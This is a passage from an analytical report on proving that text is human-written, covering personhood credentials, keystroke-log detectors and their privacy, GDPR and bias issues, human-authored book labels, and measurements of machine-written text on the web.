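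At a cent a word, a $30 credential pays for itself after 3,000 words. Even if credentials expired every month, an operator who filled a 5,000-word allowance would earn $50 from each $30 credential. To make this unprofitable, a company would have to pay less, accept fewer words per credential, or hope that large purchases push up the price of credentials.

Personhood credentials may be most useful for enforcing the results of other tests. Someone caught cheating could otherwise open a new account, but a company that requires a credential can bar the person, at least until they get another one. Suppose a company used a test as weak as Duolingo's best keystroke model, which has a 41% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and barred anyone flagged at least twice in ten submissions. If the errors were independent, it would bar 96% of people who copied every time and only 0.4% of honest writers.

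Real errors would not be independent. An honest writer who rarely revises would probably be flagged repeatedly, and a careful cheat might never be flagged, so both error rates would be higher than calculated. But the gain from ten weak tests of the same person is large enough that some of it should remain.

To bar a writer, the company must also be able to recognize them when they return. A nullifier that changes with every use doesn't allow this by itself, so the company needs a stable pseudonym for each writer. The pseudonym also lets the company link everything a writer has submitted, and enough linked essays might reveal who wrote them.

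### Whom people would accept as an issuer

In October 2024 Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, for about 90 minutes each. After watching a short video about personhood credentials, the participants discussed six situations, including banking, health care and social media, and sketched designs they would prefer.

Participants trusted governments most as issuers overall, followed by nonprofit organizations. They also preferred government documents as the basis for a credential, except for social media and language-model services. For language-model services, they most often chose a phone number, followed by an iris scan. Some accepted private companies as issuers in these two settings. One participant did not want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Another lived too far from an Orb, an iris-scanning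 device, to visit one easily.

Several participants feared what an issuer could do with everybody's information. They also worried about people selling or sharing credentials, and suggested expiry dates, random rechecks and periodic face or fingerprint scans. These measures would also help a text buyer, but they require people to hand over more of the data they were worried about. One woman who earned money from online studies thought credentials could help her by keeping bots out.

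The study is useful for the reasons participants gave, but it is a weak measure of public opinion. The group was small, 87% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 65% had a background in technology. Most had never had an iris scan, and nobody had to decide whether to enroll.

Outside critics have focused on World as an institution. Forrester's *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You're A Real Person* accepts the need for such proof but calls Worldcoin "problematic on many levels". Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* objects that Altman is selling a remedy for a problem that his other company, OpenAI, helps to cause. Adler and colleagues also have links to both companies, since several of them worked at OpenAI and they thank an employee of World's developer for his contributions. They state that they do not endorse World ID, and the many issuers they argue for would weaken its position.

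Critics can also point to World's finances. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that World's foundation raised the money in July 2026 by selling its own cryptocurrency. Bain Capital's crypto fund was one of the buyers, and three months later Bain Capital appeared among the firms adopting World ID. People who enroll may also receive the currency. Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users. Payment for enrolling also gives people a reason to sign up even if they have no use for the credential.

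An issuer might also become less trustworthy over time, and Adler and colleagues list changes of personnel among the possible reasons. In June 2026 World's developer was laying off staff, and its heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy had left in the preceding months, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing Business Insider. Those departures do not show that the system is unsafe. Regulators in several countries have restricted World's iris scanning, so a writer's access to a credential can depend on where they live.

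A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, which is the hardest problem for a text buyer. Adler and colleagues raise this as a general risk and recommend outside audits. The privacy protections make such fakes hard to spot, because a service receives only a valid proof and a new pseudonym, as it would for a real person. A developer could accept several issuers and cap the text it takes from each, but every extra issuer also gives one person another credential, and so another word allowance.

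## What certification costs in privacy and fairness

Personhood credentials use cryptography to stop services from linking one person's accounts. A writer who also hands over a keystroke log may lose that protection, because typing differs enough between people to identify the writer.

### Linking one person's sessions

Duolingo deliberately uses this. Some cheating services have a single helper take the English test for many customers, so Niu and colleagues built a system that recognizes when one person completed two different sessions. It measures how long the typist holds each key, how long they take to move between each pair of keys, and how they use the mouse, such as the curve the pointer follows just before a click. A neural network turns each session into a list of numbers, and is trained to make these lists similar for sessions by the same person and different for sessions by different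 people.

The researchers had few confirmed cases involving these helpers, so they tested the system on ordinary sessions from the first three months of 2025. They compared 3,051 pairs of sessions by the same person with 3,051 pairs by different people who had the same type of keyboard or mouse, or came from the same region.

| What the system compared | AUROC | Same-person pairs caught at 1% false alarms |
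|---|---|---|
| Typing, with an older statistical test | 86.4% | 69.4% |
| Typing, with the neural network | 98.6% | 72.9% |
| Mouse use, with the neural network | 93.6% | 39.9% |
| Typing and mouse use together | 99.3% | 89.3% |

Linking two sessions by the same person was much easier than detecting copied answers. The best detector caught 41% of copied answers at the same false-alarm rate. Some of the success in linking sessions may come from recognizing keyboards, since many people probably used the same computer both times.

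A 1% false-alarm rate is low for comparing two sessions but high for searching a database. Searching the full dataset of about 102,000 people for the author of one anonymous log would usually find the author, along with roughly 1,000 strangers. A few other clues, such as the author's city or profession, could then be enough to identify the author. Niu and colleagues intend the system to be used for searching, with every session stored in a database and the closest matches shown to human reviewers.

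A blogger who writes anonymously about her employer might publish a writing record that includes her keystroke log, to prove that she isn't a bot. An exam company or a data company that holds a log under her real name could check whether the two match. It is uncertain how far apart in time the two logs could be for this to work. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) describes TypeFormer, a model that verifies typists from as few as five earlier sessions, but notes that earlier work had not measured how such models' accuracy changes as the gap between sessions grows.

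### Deleted words and health

A full log also contains everything the writer typed and then deleted. Duolingo records the exact key, the cursor position and the length of the text at each keypress, which is enough to replay the writing. If the KLiCKe essays are typical, a company buying text with full logs would receive about one discarded word for every three submitted. The discarded words might include a source's name or an accusation the writer decided not to make.

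Much of this exposure is avoidable. Duolingo's copy-typing detector doesn't need to know which letters were typed, so a recorder could delete them before the log leaves the writer's computer. The buyer would then need some other way to check that the log matches the text.

There is less evidence that typing patterns reveal health conditions than privacy arguments sometimes suggest. Condrey writes that they can reveal early Parkinson's disease, tremor and fatigue, but cites a 1986 review of research on transcription typing, which is weak support for a claim about diagnosis. A more mundane inference is unavoidable, though, because a log that can show a writer thinking before a sentence also shows how long the thinking took. An employer might want to know that, but it would be a poor measure of ability, since most keystroke features vary so much between assignments by the same writer.

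### When typing data become biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data in Article 4(14) as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, so data derived from it can qualify. Article 9(1) separately prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

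Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), decided that World's iris scans fall under Article 9 of the GDPR because they are used to identify people. World's foundation had argued that it was not identifying anybody, since it did not know its users' names and wanted only to establish that each was a person. BayLDA replied that identifying someone means picking one individual out of many, which does not require a name. World does this by comparing each new iris code, a numerical summary of the iris pattern, with all the codes already enrolled and refusing people who match.

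If regulators applied the same reasoning to typing, the treatment of a log would depend on what a company did with it:

- Storing a raw log would probably not count as biometric processing, just as storing a photograph usually doesn't. The log would still be personal data if someone could connect it to the writer.
- Running a copy-typing detector would fall outside Article 9(1), because the detector looks for signs of copying and does not try to recognize the typist.
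- Comparing a new writer's typing with everybody else's, to catch people opening second accounts, would fall inside it.
- Checking a writer only against their own earlier typing is less clear. BayLDA quotes a document from the law's drafting which indicates that the rule would not cover simple authentication.

On this reading, Condrey's statement that typing patterns are biometric identifiers under Article 9 is too broad. But a company that collects logs only to detect copying would lose its exemption from the stricter rules if it later used them to recognize barred writers. Article 9 also covers health data, so it would apply to a log used to look for signs of illness.

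### Where the iris rulings stand

Regulators have objected more to World's methods than to the idea of proving personhood. In March 2024, Spain's High Court upheld the data protection authority's temporary ban on World. JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) attributes the ban to complaints that World had collected minors' data, given people too little information to consent properly, and prevented them from withdrawing consent.

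BayLDA announced its decision that December. It reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes in plain text for almost ten months, and pointed out that a person cannot "grow" a new eye after a leak. By then World had switched to a system that splits each code into shares held by different parties. BayLDA ordered the foundation to delete both the old codes and the shares, to get explicit consent in future, and to let people have their data erased. Failing to comply with any of the main orders would cost it €50,000. World appealed, according to Euronews (2024), and the deadlines start only when the decision becomes final.

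World had objected that relying on consent would defeat the system's purpose, and that letting users cancel their World ID and have their codes erased had already made it less useful. The objection has some force, since a person whose code is erased can enroll again. A text buyer that used typing profiles to keep out known cheats would face the same conflict between erasing people's data on request and recognizing them if they return.

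Kenya's High Court went further on payment and barred World from obtaining consent by offering people digital tokens, as CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection* reports. Mariblock's *Kenyan court orders Worldcoin to delete all biometric data* reports that the court also gave World seven days to delete all the biometric data it had collected in the country, partly because the company had not assessed the risks beforehand. A company that pays for essays might argue that it is buying the text and not the log, but a writer who refuses to supply the log earns nothing.

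In January 2026 World's developer, Tools for Humanity, told the Spanish authority that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month. It now kept each user's data encrypted on their own phone, and it planned to offer benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. The authority, AEPD (2026), issued a preventive warning, which is not a finding of a violation. It thought the scans could still amount to biometric processing, and it doubted that users fully controlled data they could reach only through the company's app. It also wanted the company to consider whether a non-biometric method would work. On 16 February the agency announced that the relaunch was postponed (MLex, *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*, 2026).

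In its warning, Spain's AEPD considers a well-designed biometric check on a person's own device less intrusive, in many settings, than identification against a large database. A certifier that only needs to know whether the same person is still at the keyboard could run such a check on the writer's device.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Niu and colleagues checked whether their copy-typing detector wrongly flagged honest people at similar rates in different parts of the world. They set the threshold to flag 1% of clean answers overall, then calculated the rate for each large region.

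| Region | Share of test takers | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Asia | 25.5% | 1.49% |
| Eastern Asia | 13.0% | 2.79% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12.9% | 0.32% |
| Northern America | 9.6% | 0.23% |
| Western Asia | 7.1% | 0.50% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.8% | 0.49% |
| South-eastern Asia | 6.3% | 0.31% |

They describe the differences as small, which is fair for the share of honest people the detector clears, 97.2% in Eastern Asia and 99.8% in Northern America. But an honest test taker in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America. Eastern and Southern Asia together accounted for 38% of the test takers and roughly three quarters of the wrongful flags. The ratio is uncertain because the Northern American figure probably rests on about six flagged answers, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

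The cause is unknown. Some of the "clean" answers may have come from cheats that reviewers missed, and if there were more of them in Eastern Asia, some of the flags there were correct. Honest test takers could also have different typing habits in different regions. Those who have practised set phrases, or who work out a whole sentence before typing it, would revise less and look more like copiers.

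Rules that depend on repeated flags widen the gap. If a company barred anyone flagged at least twice in ten submissions, and the errors were independent, it would bar 3% of honest writers from Eastern Asia and 0.02% of those from Northern America. A 12-fold difference in error rates would become a more than 100-fold difference in bans. Discarding flagged text without barring its writers would harm them less, but the developer would still lose a larger share of the text from some regions than from others.

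The Duolingo comparison does not isolate the effect of writing in a second language, since the exam is for people proving their English. Niu and colleagues cite evidence that some text detectors disproportionately flag non-native writers, and they keep a human reviewer in the process for this reason. Keystroke evidence does not depend on a writer's prose style, but it can introduce a different bias. Someone who drafts in Polish, translates the draft on paper and then types up the English will produce a keystroke log like that of someone copying another person's text.

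Dictation leaves few key presses in a keystroke log. Speech software inserts whole phrases at once, and many recorders would log them as pasted text. Some defenses against forgery would make this problem worse. Condrey's Witnessd accepts a key press only if the keyboard hardware also reported it, so it would probably reject input from speech software, on-screen keyboards and eye trackers, which many disabled writers depend on. Dropping the requirement would let forged key presses through. A better solution might be for assistive programs to sign a statement of what they entered, as AI programs would under Condrey's proposal for tool receipts. The certificate's reliability would then depend on how well those programs reject fake speech or eye movements.

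Niu and colleagues also left out answers with non-standard key codes, which may have excluded some people who use unusual input devices. The study's false-alarm rates therefore don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag them.

### Proving something about a log without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could let a writer keep the log private. Condrey's 2026 design for this, ZK-PoP, has the writer's own computer check the log and send out only a proof that it passed. Every 30 seconds the software calculates a set of typing features, 12 in the basic version. For each feature f it publishes a commitment:

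C = gᶠ · hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values and r is a random number that stays secret. The random number hides f completely, but the writer cannot later pretend that f had a different value. The software then proves that the hidden value satisfies

μ − 3σ ≤ f ≤ μ + 3σ

where μ is the average for a large population and σ is the standard deviation. The same proof covers the order of the timestamps, the chain of document versions and the computing work that shows time has passed. For an hour of writing, a recent Apple laptop chip took 23 seconds to generate the proofs, and an older Intel laptop chip took about 70. In simulations, adding zero-knowledge proofs reduced accuracy only from 97.1% to 96.8%.

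The company receives no timings or deleted sentences, but it still learns whether the writer passed each check and the claimed length of the session. A writer whose typing falls outside the accepted range cannot produce a valid proof for that check, and the company can see that it is missing, so the design gives ordinary typists the most privacy. Condrey acknowledges that older people, people with motor or visual impairments, and people who write in non-Latin scripts are likely to fall near the edges of the population. Widening the range from two standard deviations to four would admit more of them, but it cut accuracy in simulation from 96.1% to 91.5%.

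Even typical writers could have trouble. If each feature stays within its range 99.73% of the time, as a bell curve predicts, an honest writer passes all 12 in a given check with probability

0.9973¹² ≈ 0.968

Condrey's tiny probabilities that a forger would succeed assume that a session must pass every check. An hour-long session has 120 checks, and an honest writer has a 0.968 chance of passing each one. If the checks were independent, this rule would reject 98% of honest hour-long sessions, because 0.968¹²⁰ is about 0.02. Condrey's additional tests to stop well-informed forgers make the problem worse. Against the strongest simulated forger, the equal error rate (the rate at which false rejections and false acceptances are equally common) is 32.9%, so an honest writer would fail about 40 of the 120 checks. Any usable version would have to tolerate many failures, and the published odds against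 forgery would then no longer apply.

Condrey also took the averages and standard deviations behind these ranges from 168,000 people copying short phrases, which is the wrong activity for certifying composition. A copy-typist should therefore fit the ranges very well.

ZK-PoP relies on two differences between composing and copying to catch copy-typists. One is that when people compose, the timing at one moment is slightly correlated with the timing just before (Condrey measures a correlation of 0.111), while copying supposedly has almost no such correlation. But the near-zero figure comes from replaying randomly drawn timings, not from people copying text. In January 2026 Condrey had called the timing difference between composing and copying "security-irrelevant" because it was too small to use without rejecting too many honest writers. These figures are not much of a reason to change that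 view.

The other difference is in revision. Using it doesn't contradict the January paper, which expressly left it out. Composers of academic texts revised far more than copiers, with a revision ratio of 0.23 against 0.02. Condrey reports that, at the chosen threshold, the test wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of pure copiers. The cheating in these tests was simulated, and text that mixes real composition with pasted AI passages still passes. The 4.1% is an average over academic writing, and a novelist typing up chapters from a notebook would be much more likely to be wrongly rejected.

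Checking revisions reduces the privacy that ZK-PoP is meant to protect, because the writer has to disclose statistics about their edits after the proof. The log stays on the writer's computer, but inside the certifier's software, and AEPD had doubts about a similar arrangement in World's app. Condrey assumes that institutions will require the evidence and treat anyone who declines to provide it as having failed, but leaves open whether they should. Under such a rule, someone who dictates would also fail, because they have no typing record to provide.

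## Human-authored labels now in use

The Authors Guild in the United States, the Society of Authors in Britain and the Writers' Union of Canada run schemes called Human Authored, whose labels now appear on books. All three schemes rely on a declaration that the author signs, which is much less demanding than providing a keystroke log.

### Taking the author's word

The Authors Guild's label came first, in January 2025. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) describes the original procedure, in which an author logged in to a portal, entered the book's details, signed a license agreement and received a numbered mark to print on the cover or spine. Only Guild members could use it, and only for single-author books.

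In early 2026 the Authors Guild opened its human-authored label to anyone with a book published in the United States. Non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity to an outside company. Every co-author must sign, registering more than ten titles a year requires special permission, and readers can look up titles in a public database. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to the Guild's chief executive, cited in Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

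Literary Hub reports that authors submit their work for third-party verification. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, however, the outside company checks the author's identity, and nobody vets the book. A reader who sees a certification mark could easily assume, as Literary Hub did, that someone had checked the text.

The British scheme opened at the London Book Fair in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored*, written for the Society of Authors, that it had more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September. The Society hopes to add illustrated works and eventually admit non-members. The law firm Wiggin, in *AI and Copyright*, describes the same two elements as in the American scheme, a signed declaration and a searchable database.

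The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November 2026. John Degen, who worked on the launch, writes in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that close to a hundred authors had registered by the next morning. The union has almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing tools. Only members can use the scheme, which for now excludes books with more than one author.

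The British and Canadian labels accept only books published since 2020. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* explains that machine writing before then was "exceedingly rare to non-existent". The Authors Guild has no cut-off, but a novel's 1995 publication date is much better evidence that a human wrote it than a signature is.

### Where the rules draw the line

The Authors Guild's definition requires that humans wrote the text, apart from a "de minimis" (trifling) amount. It originally added that authors could use AI for brainstorming and outlining. After authors complained, the Guild removed both words, accepting in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that a detailed outline from a chatbot could replace the author's creativity. The Guild now allows AI outlining only "at a very high level", according to its FAQ. Using AI to develop characters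 and plot goes against the spirit of the mark, even if the text contains no AI-written sentences.

The Canadian definition is newer and more permissive. It allows writers to use AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that does not generate text. The British scheme also permits brainstorming and research.

The "Human Authored" labels in Canada and the United States have different rules on whether the author must supply the story. If a novelist writes every sentence herself but follows a chapter-by-chapter plan from a chatbot, her book qualifies for the Canadian label. It goes against the spirit of the U.S. label, although it may still meet the formal definition, which concerns only the text.

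The Guild accepts spelling and grammar tools that change single words, but rejects tools that rewrite whole sentences or appreciably change the text. It sets no numerical limit on changes. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks label text as AI prose even after their lightest AI editing, which would typically change about 1,600 words of an 80,000-word novel. An author who accepted that many spelling and grammar corrections would presumably still qualify for the Guild's mark, so the two labels could conflict even if both were applied correctly.

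The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a translator may register a translation, but that the declaration then covers only the translation. By that wording, a human translation of a machine-written novel would qualify. The Guild also certifies translations separately and asks that the label make clear which work it covers. A novelist who writes in Polish and has a model translate the book into English could label the Polish book but not the English one.

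### After a false declaration

The Guild's logo is a certification mark, a type of trademark that the owner licenses to people whose goods meet a standard. Anyone who prints it without a license infringes the trademark. An author who signs the license for a novel written by a chatbot also breaks a contract and may be defrauding customers. The Guild says it would send cease-and-desist letters, ask retailers to take the book down, and sue if necessary. It expects that a lawsuit could cost it six figures.

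The Guild does not screen manuscripts, because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to test for AI-generated material, so enforcement can begin only after someone discovers a false declaration. It plans to have at least one employee watching for misuse and asks readers to report it.

Detectors can catch the crudest frauds. In Desai and colleagues' study, the detector Pangram caught nearly all of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged no human ones. Given the size of that sample, its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.03%. If books resemble the texts in the study, testing each of the Guild's 5,000 titles once would wrongly flag one or two at most. A detector would be much less useful for deciding whether an author had let a tool rewrite too many sentences, and it could not detect that a chatbot had outlined a text written by a human.

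The Guild's identity check limits fraud because a fraudster needs a new identity for every ten titles a year. It works like a crude personhood credential without the anonymity. But someone with one real identity can still certify ten chatbot-written novels for $100.

Critics object that a self-certified label amounts to an honor system. The Guild replies that publishing already relies on such promises. Authors warrant to their publishers that a book is their own work, publishers sign without checking, and both rely on the legal liability for breaking the agreement. The comparison is fair legally, but a publisher usually edits the manuscript over many months, talks to the author, and can withhold money. The Guild has only a signature and a verified name, and the reader who relies on the mark has no contract with the author.

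In Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, the organizer of a separate pledge scheme accepts that anybody can lie. The organizer says that authors who knowingly used generative AI would lose their place on the list and have to remove the seal from their work.

Degen rejects the demand for proof. People asked him almost immediately how the union would check that authors were using the label honestly. He answers that his own declaration, on the crime novel *Seldom Seen Road*, is "not about proof" but a promise to the reader. He says he has years of drafts to support it and no interest in being made to show them. He also objects to people who run prize-winning work through detectors and publicly accuse its authors. He writes that much of this has targeted emerging writers of colour, though he gives no figures.

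A promise of this kind is persuasive when the writer has a reputation to lose. It does little for a writer already under suspicion, because someone who would falsely deny using a chatbot would probably have signed the declaration falsely too. If Degen were accused, his drafts would help him far more than his logo. A writer who had kept no drafts would have little evidence beyond the finished text and their word.

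### Books By People

Books By People, a British company, asks for evidence of the writing process. Publishers fill in a questionnaire about their AI policies and pay a membership fee based on their turnover and the number of titles they want certified. For each title, the company does what it calls a short review of "creation accounts, manuscript history, and signature analysis".

The company's website does not explain the last of these terms. Cloudmax (2026), a Taiwanese company summarizing a WIRED report, describes specialized analysis tools combined with human review, along with the author's statement and the manuscript's revision history. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, a Norwegian news item, adds that publishers must first give an interview and that the review also draws on copyright agreements.

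Rare Book Monthly quotes the company's definition of "organic literature". People must conceive and write the book, and its structure, voice and character development must come from the author. AI may help with spelling or formatting but may not generate or rewrite meaningful content. This definition would exclude the novelist who used a chatbot's chapter plan, whom the Canadian scheme accepts.

A revision history is process-based evidence, but much coarser than a keystroke log. It might consist of an early outline, three drafts and an editor's comments, spread over two years. It suits a novel better than a keystroke log does because it works whether the author typed, dictated or wrote by hand, and it doesn't reveal the author's typing rhythm.

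Draft evidence is also easier to fake. A model that can write a finished chapter can write a clumsier early version of it, and file dates are weak evidence if the author controls the computer. Drafts that someone else received at the time are much stronger evidence, because a half-finished manuscript in an editor's inbox from 2024 would be hard to fabricate later. Books By People may therefore benefit from working through publishers, who hold some of that correspondence. But publishers also pay the fee and want the mark, which gives them a conflict of interest.

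The company's description of the review includes no error rates, so readers can't tell how often it would accept a book with invented drafts or reject an honest author who works in a single file and overwrites it every day. Cloudmax reports that some people in publishing worry about wrongly rejecting authors, since that could damage a writer's reputation.

Writing recorders such as Grammarly's Authorship would supply more detailed evidence, but an author would have to switch one on at the start, because it cannot reconstruct how an existing book was written. Its labels would reveal a pasted chapter, but not an 80,000-word novel retyped from a phone screen. Retyping a novel of that length would take about 27 hours at 50 words a minute.

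### What the trademark registration means

Books By People says on its website that the UK government's Intellectual Property Office has "examined and approved" its regulations. That process is more limited than a test of the method, although readers could take the wording to mean that the state has tested it.

The company applied for a certification mark in November 2025. British trademark law requires the owner of such a mark to file regulations on who may use it, what it certifies, how the owner will test for that, and how to resolve disputes. In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) announced that the registrar had provisionally accepted the regulations and would register the mark if nobody opposed it. The office had registered it by October, according to Cloudmax's summary of the WIRED report.

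Registration gives the company a legal right to stop others from using the mark, and it means that an official found the written rules acceptable. The government does not examine each book or guarantee that no AI was used. An official who approves a rule that reviewers will look at drafts may not know how well reviewers can spot fake ones.

Five publishers had joined by October, and the first books with the mark were due before the end of 2026. It is therefore far smaller than schemes that rely on a signature.

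| Scheme | What the author or publisher provides | AI help the rules allow | Who checks | What backs the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Proof of identity and a signed license | Trifling amounts of text, word-level corrections, very general outlining | Nobody checks the text; an outside company checks the identity of non-members | Contract and trademark law |
| Society of Authors | A signed declaration | Spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming, research | The author | The declaration and a searchable database |
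| Writers' Union of Canada | A signed declaration | Any use that does not generate text, including outlining | The author | A legal declaration |
| Books By People | An account of how the book came about, its revision history and other records | Spelling and formatting | The company's reviewers, with software | The review and trademark law |

### Disclosure in the contract

Publishers disagree about whether to label at all. In October 2026, 18 German-language children's publishers, including Ravensburger and dtv, presented a joint label at the Frankfurt Book Fair. Its wording translates as "By people: written, designed, checked" (Hesse, 2026, *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein*). It is meant to help parents and booksellers recognize books that people created and edited. "Checked" seems to refer to editorial control, but a buyer could mistake it for a check on who wrote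 the book.

Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket AI-free sticker was unworkable, and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, as Entangled Text reports. Belgian publishers, meanwhile, were considering a no-AI mark.

A disclosure clause has a clear advantage over a sticker. A sticker must class every book as human-written or not, and the writers' organizations have not agreed on where to draw that line. In a contract, the novelist with the chatbot's chapter plan can say that she used one, and the publisher can decide whether that is acceptable. The publisher is also well placed to act on a false answer, since it has a contract with the author and may still owe them money. But the disclosure is only the author's word, and readers learn of it only if the publisher passes it on.

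The Austrian choice also bears on the complaint that human-authored labels put the burden on the wrong people. The Guild agrees that books with significant AI-generated text should be the ones labelled, and has lobbied since 2023 for laws requiring disclosure. Dillon describes similar frustration at the Society of Authors over the British government's failure to require AI labelling from technology companies. Both organisations present their own marks partly as something writers can use in the meantime.

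While labels remain voluntary, the lack of one is almost no evidence of how a book was written. A Canadian novel may lack the mark because a chatbot wrote it, it has two authors, its author never joined the union, or it came out in 2019. A developer could use the marks to find some human text, but could not treat everything else as suspect.

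## How much machine-written text reaches training corpora

Labels marking text as human-authored cover a few thousand books, while a training corpus draws on billions of unlabeled web pages. To estimate how many of those pages a model wrote, researchers have to run a text detector on a sample. Five large studies did this in 2026, with headline figures from 7% to 50%.

### Five measurements

Four of the five studies used Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scored pages in all languages, while Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scored English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, an agency that advises companies on search traffic, covers only articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) judged whole websites and counted a site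 as machine-written only if a model wrote most of its prose. The fifth study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), used the Internet Archive and took each page as it looked when first archived.

Two of the detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, are free. Open Pangram is a public version of the commercial detector Pangram. Binoculars classifies a text by how predictable it is to two related language models.

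| Study | Sample | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% of English-only pages (Open Pangram) | 28% in English, 64% in other languages (Open Pangram) | 24% of pages in August 2026, corrected for errors |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | About 1% | Not reported | 10% of pages in July 2026 |
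| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly samples of new English pages, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | None in small tests | None in small tests | About 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published from 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4 to 1.8% | 0.1 to 2.0% | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | About 2% of sites, but every site made with some 2026 models | 7.3% of all sites, 20.9% of those first archived in 2026 |

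Pangram v3 scored perfectly in tests on 20 machine-written and 20 human-written texts at each length, too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. A crawl includes pages that people wrote fifteen years ago. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of Pew's pages showed signs of AI authorship, but among pages dated after ChatGPT's release the share was 35%. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical of the rest.

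Page age also explains how Graphite can report a plateau while Visokay and colleagues report acceleration. In Graphite's data, the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. In Visokay and colleagues' data, the share of all crawled pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If models write half of new pages but only a quarter of existing ones, the overall share will keep rising even if publishers' habits don't change.

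The studies also count mixed authorship differently. Visokay and colleagues include any page that a model edited in their count, Graphite counts an article only if AI wrote most of it, and He and Govindan deliberately count a site of AI-polished human prose as human. The choice of detector can also change how mixed text is counted, even if researchers don't intend it to. On 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%.

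Detector errors can push an estimate in either direction. Let q be the share of pages flagged, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The true share p then satisfies

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a, so p = (q − a) / (1 − m − a)

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version that combines two detectors and lets the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. They measured false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, counting every flagged page as a mistake. Pangram 4, a newer commercial model, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from those crawls, which supports that assumption.

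The formula implies that Open Pangram would flag about 27% of English-only pages if 33% were machine-written, which is the estimate for August 2026. On pages that mix English with another language, its false-alarm rate was 28.5%, so it would flag about 37% of them, although the corrected estimate is that 20% are machine-written.

The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10% and the 33% for English-only pages, since both studies applied Open Pangram to Common Crawl a month apart. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of all captures. If the detector had flagged none of the excluded pages, the share across all captures would be 19%. Pew also did not correct for machine text the detector missed. At a 28% miss rate, leaving out that correction would lower 19% to 14%. Pew used a stricter threshold, judging by its lower false-alarm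 rate, and ran the detector on each page's whole text, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other boilerplate. These differences could plausibly explain the remaining gap. The higher figure is more relevant to corpus builders, because their usual filters also remove very short pages.

### Pages published and pages read

Machine text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many important sites link to a domain. They estimate that 12% of pages contain AI text in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 28% in the least central group, which includes the sites of dog walkers and roofing contractors. The figure is about 6% for government and university pages and 30% for .com pages. Machine text also appears on closely edited sites such as Wikipedia. In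 *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) found that detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, at thresholds that flagged 1% of older ones.

It is less clear whether readers see this text. Graphite reports that machine-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. In 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, however, He and Govindan found at least one mostly machine-written site in the top 20 results 64% of the time. These sites ranked about as high as others. The findings concern different search engines, and content farms write for how-to queries.

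Crawlers collect pages whether or not anyone reads them, so the AI share of published pages matters more for training than the AI share of pages people read. Developers combine many crawls. Based on the growth rates above, a corpus that gave equal weight to every crawl from 2019 to August 2026 would contain roughly 6% AI-written or AI-edited pages. Removing repeated captures would probably raise that share, because crawlers repeatedly capture the same old human-written pages.

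### Text bought from people

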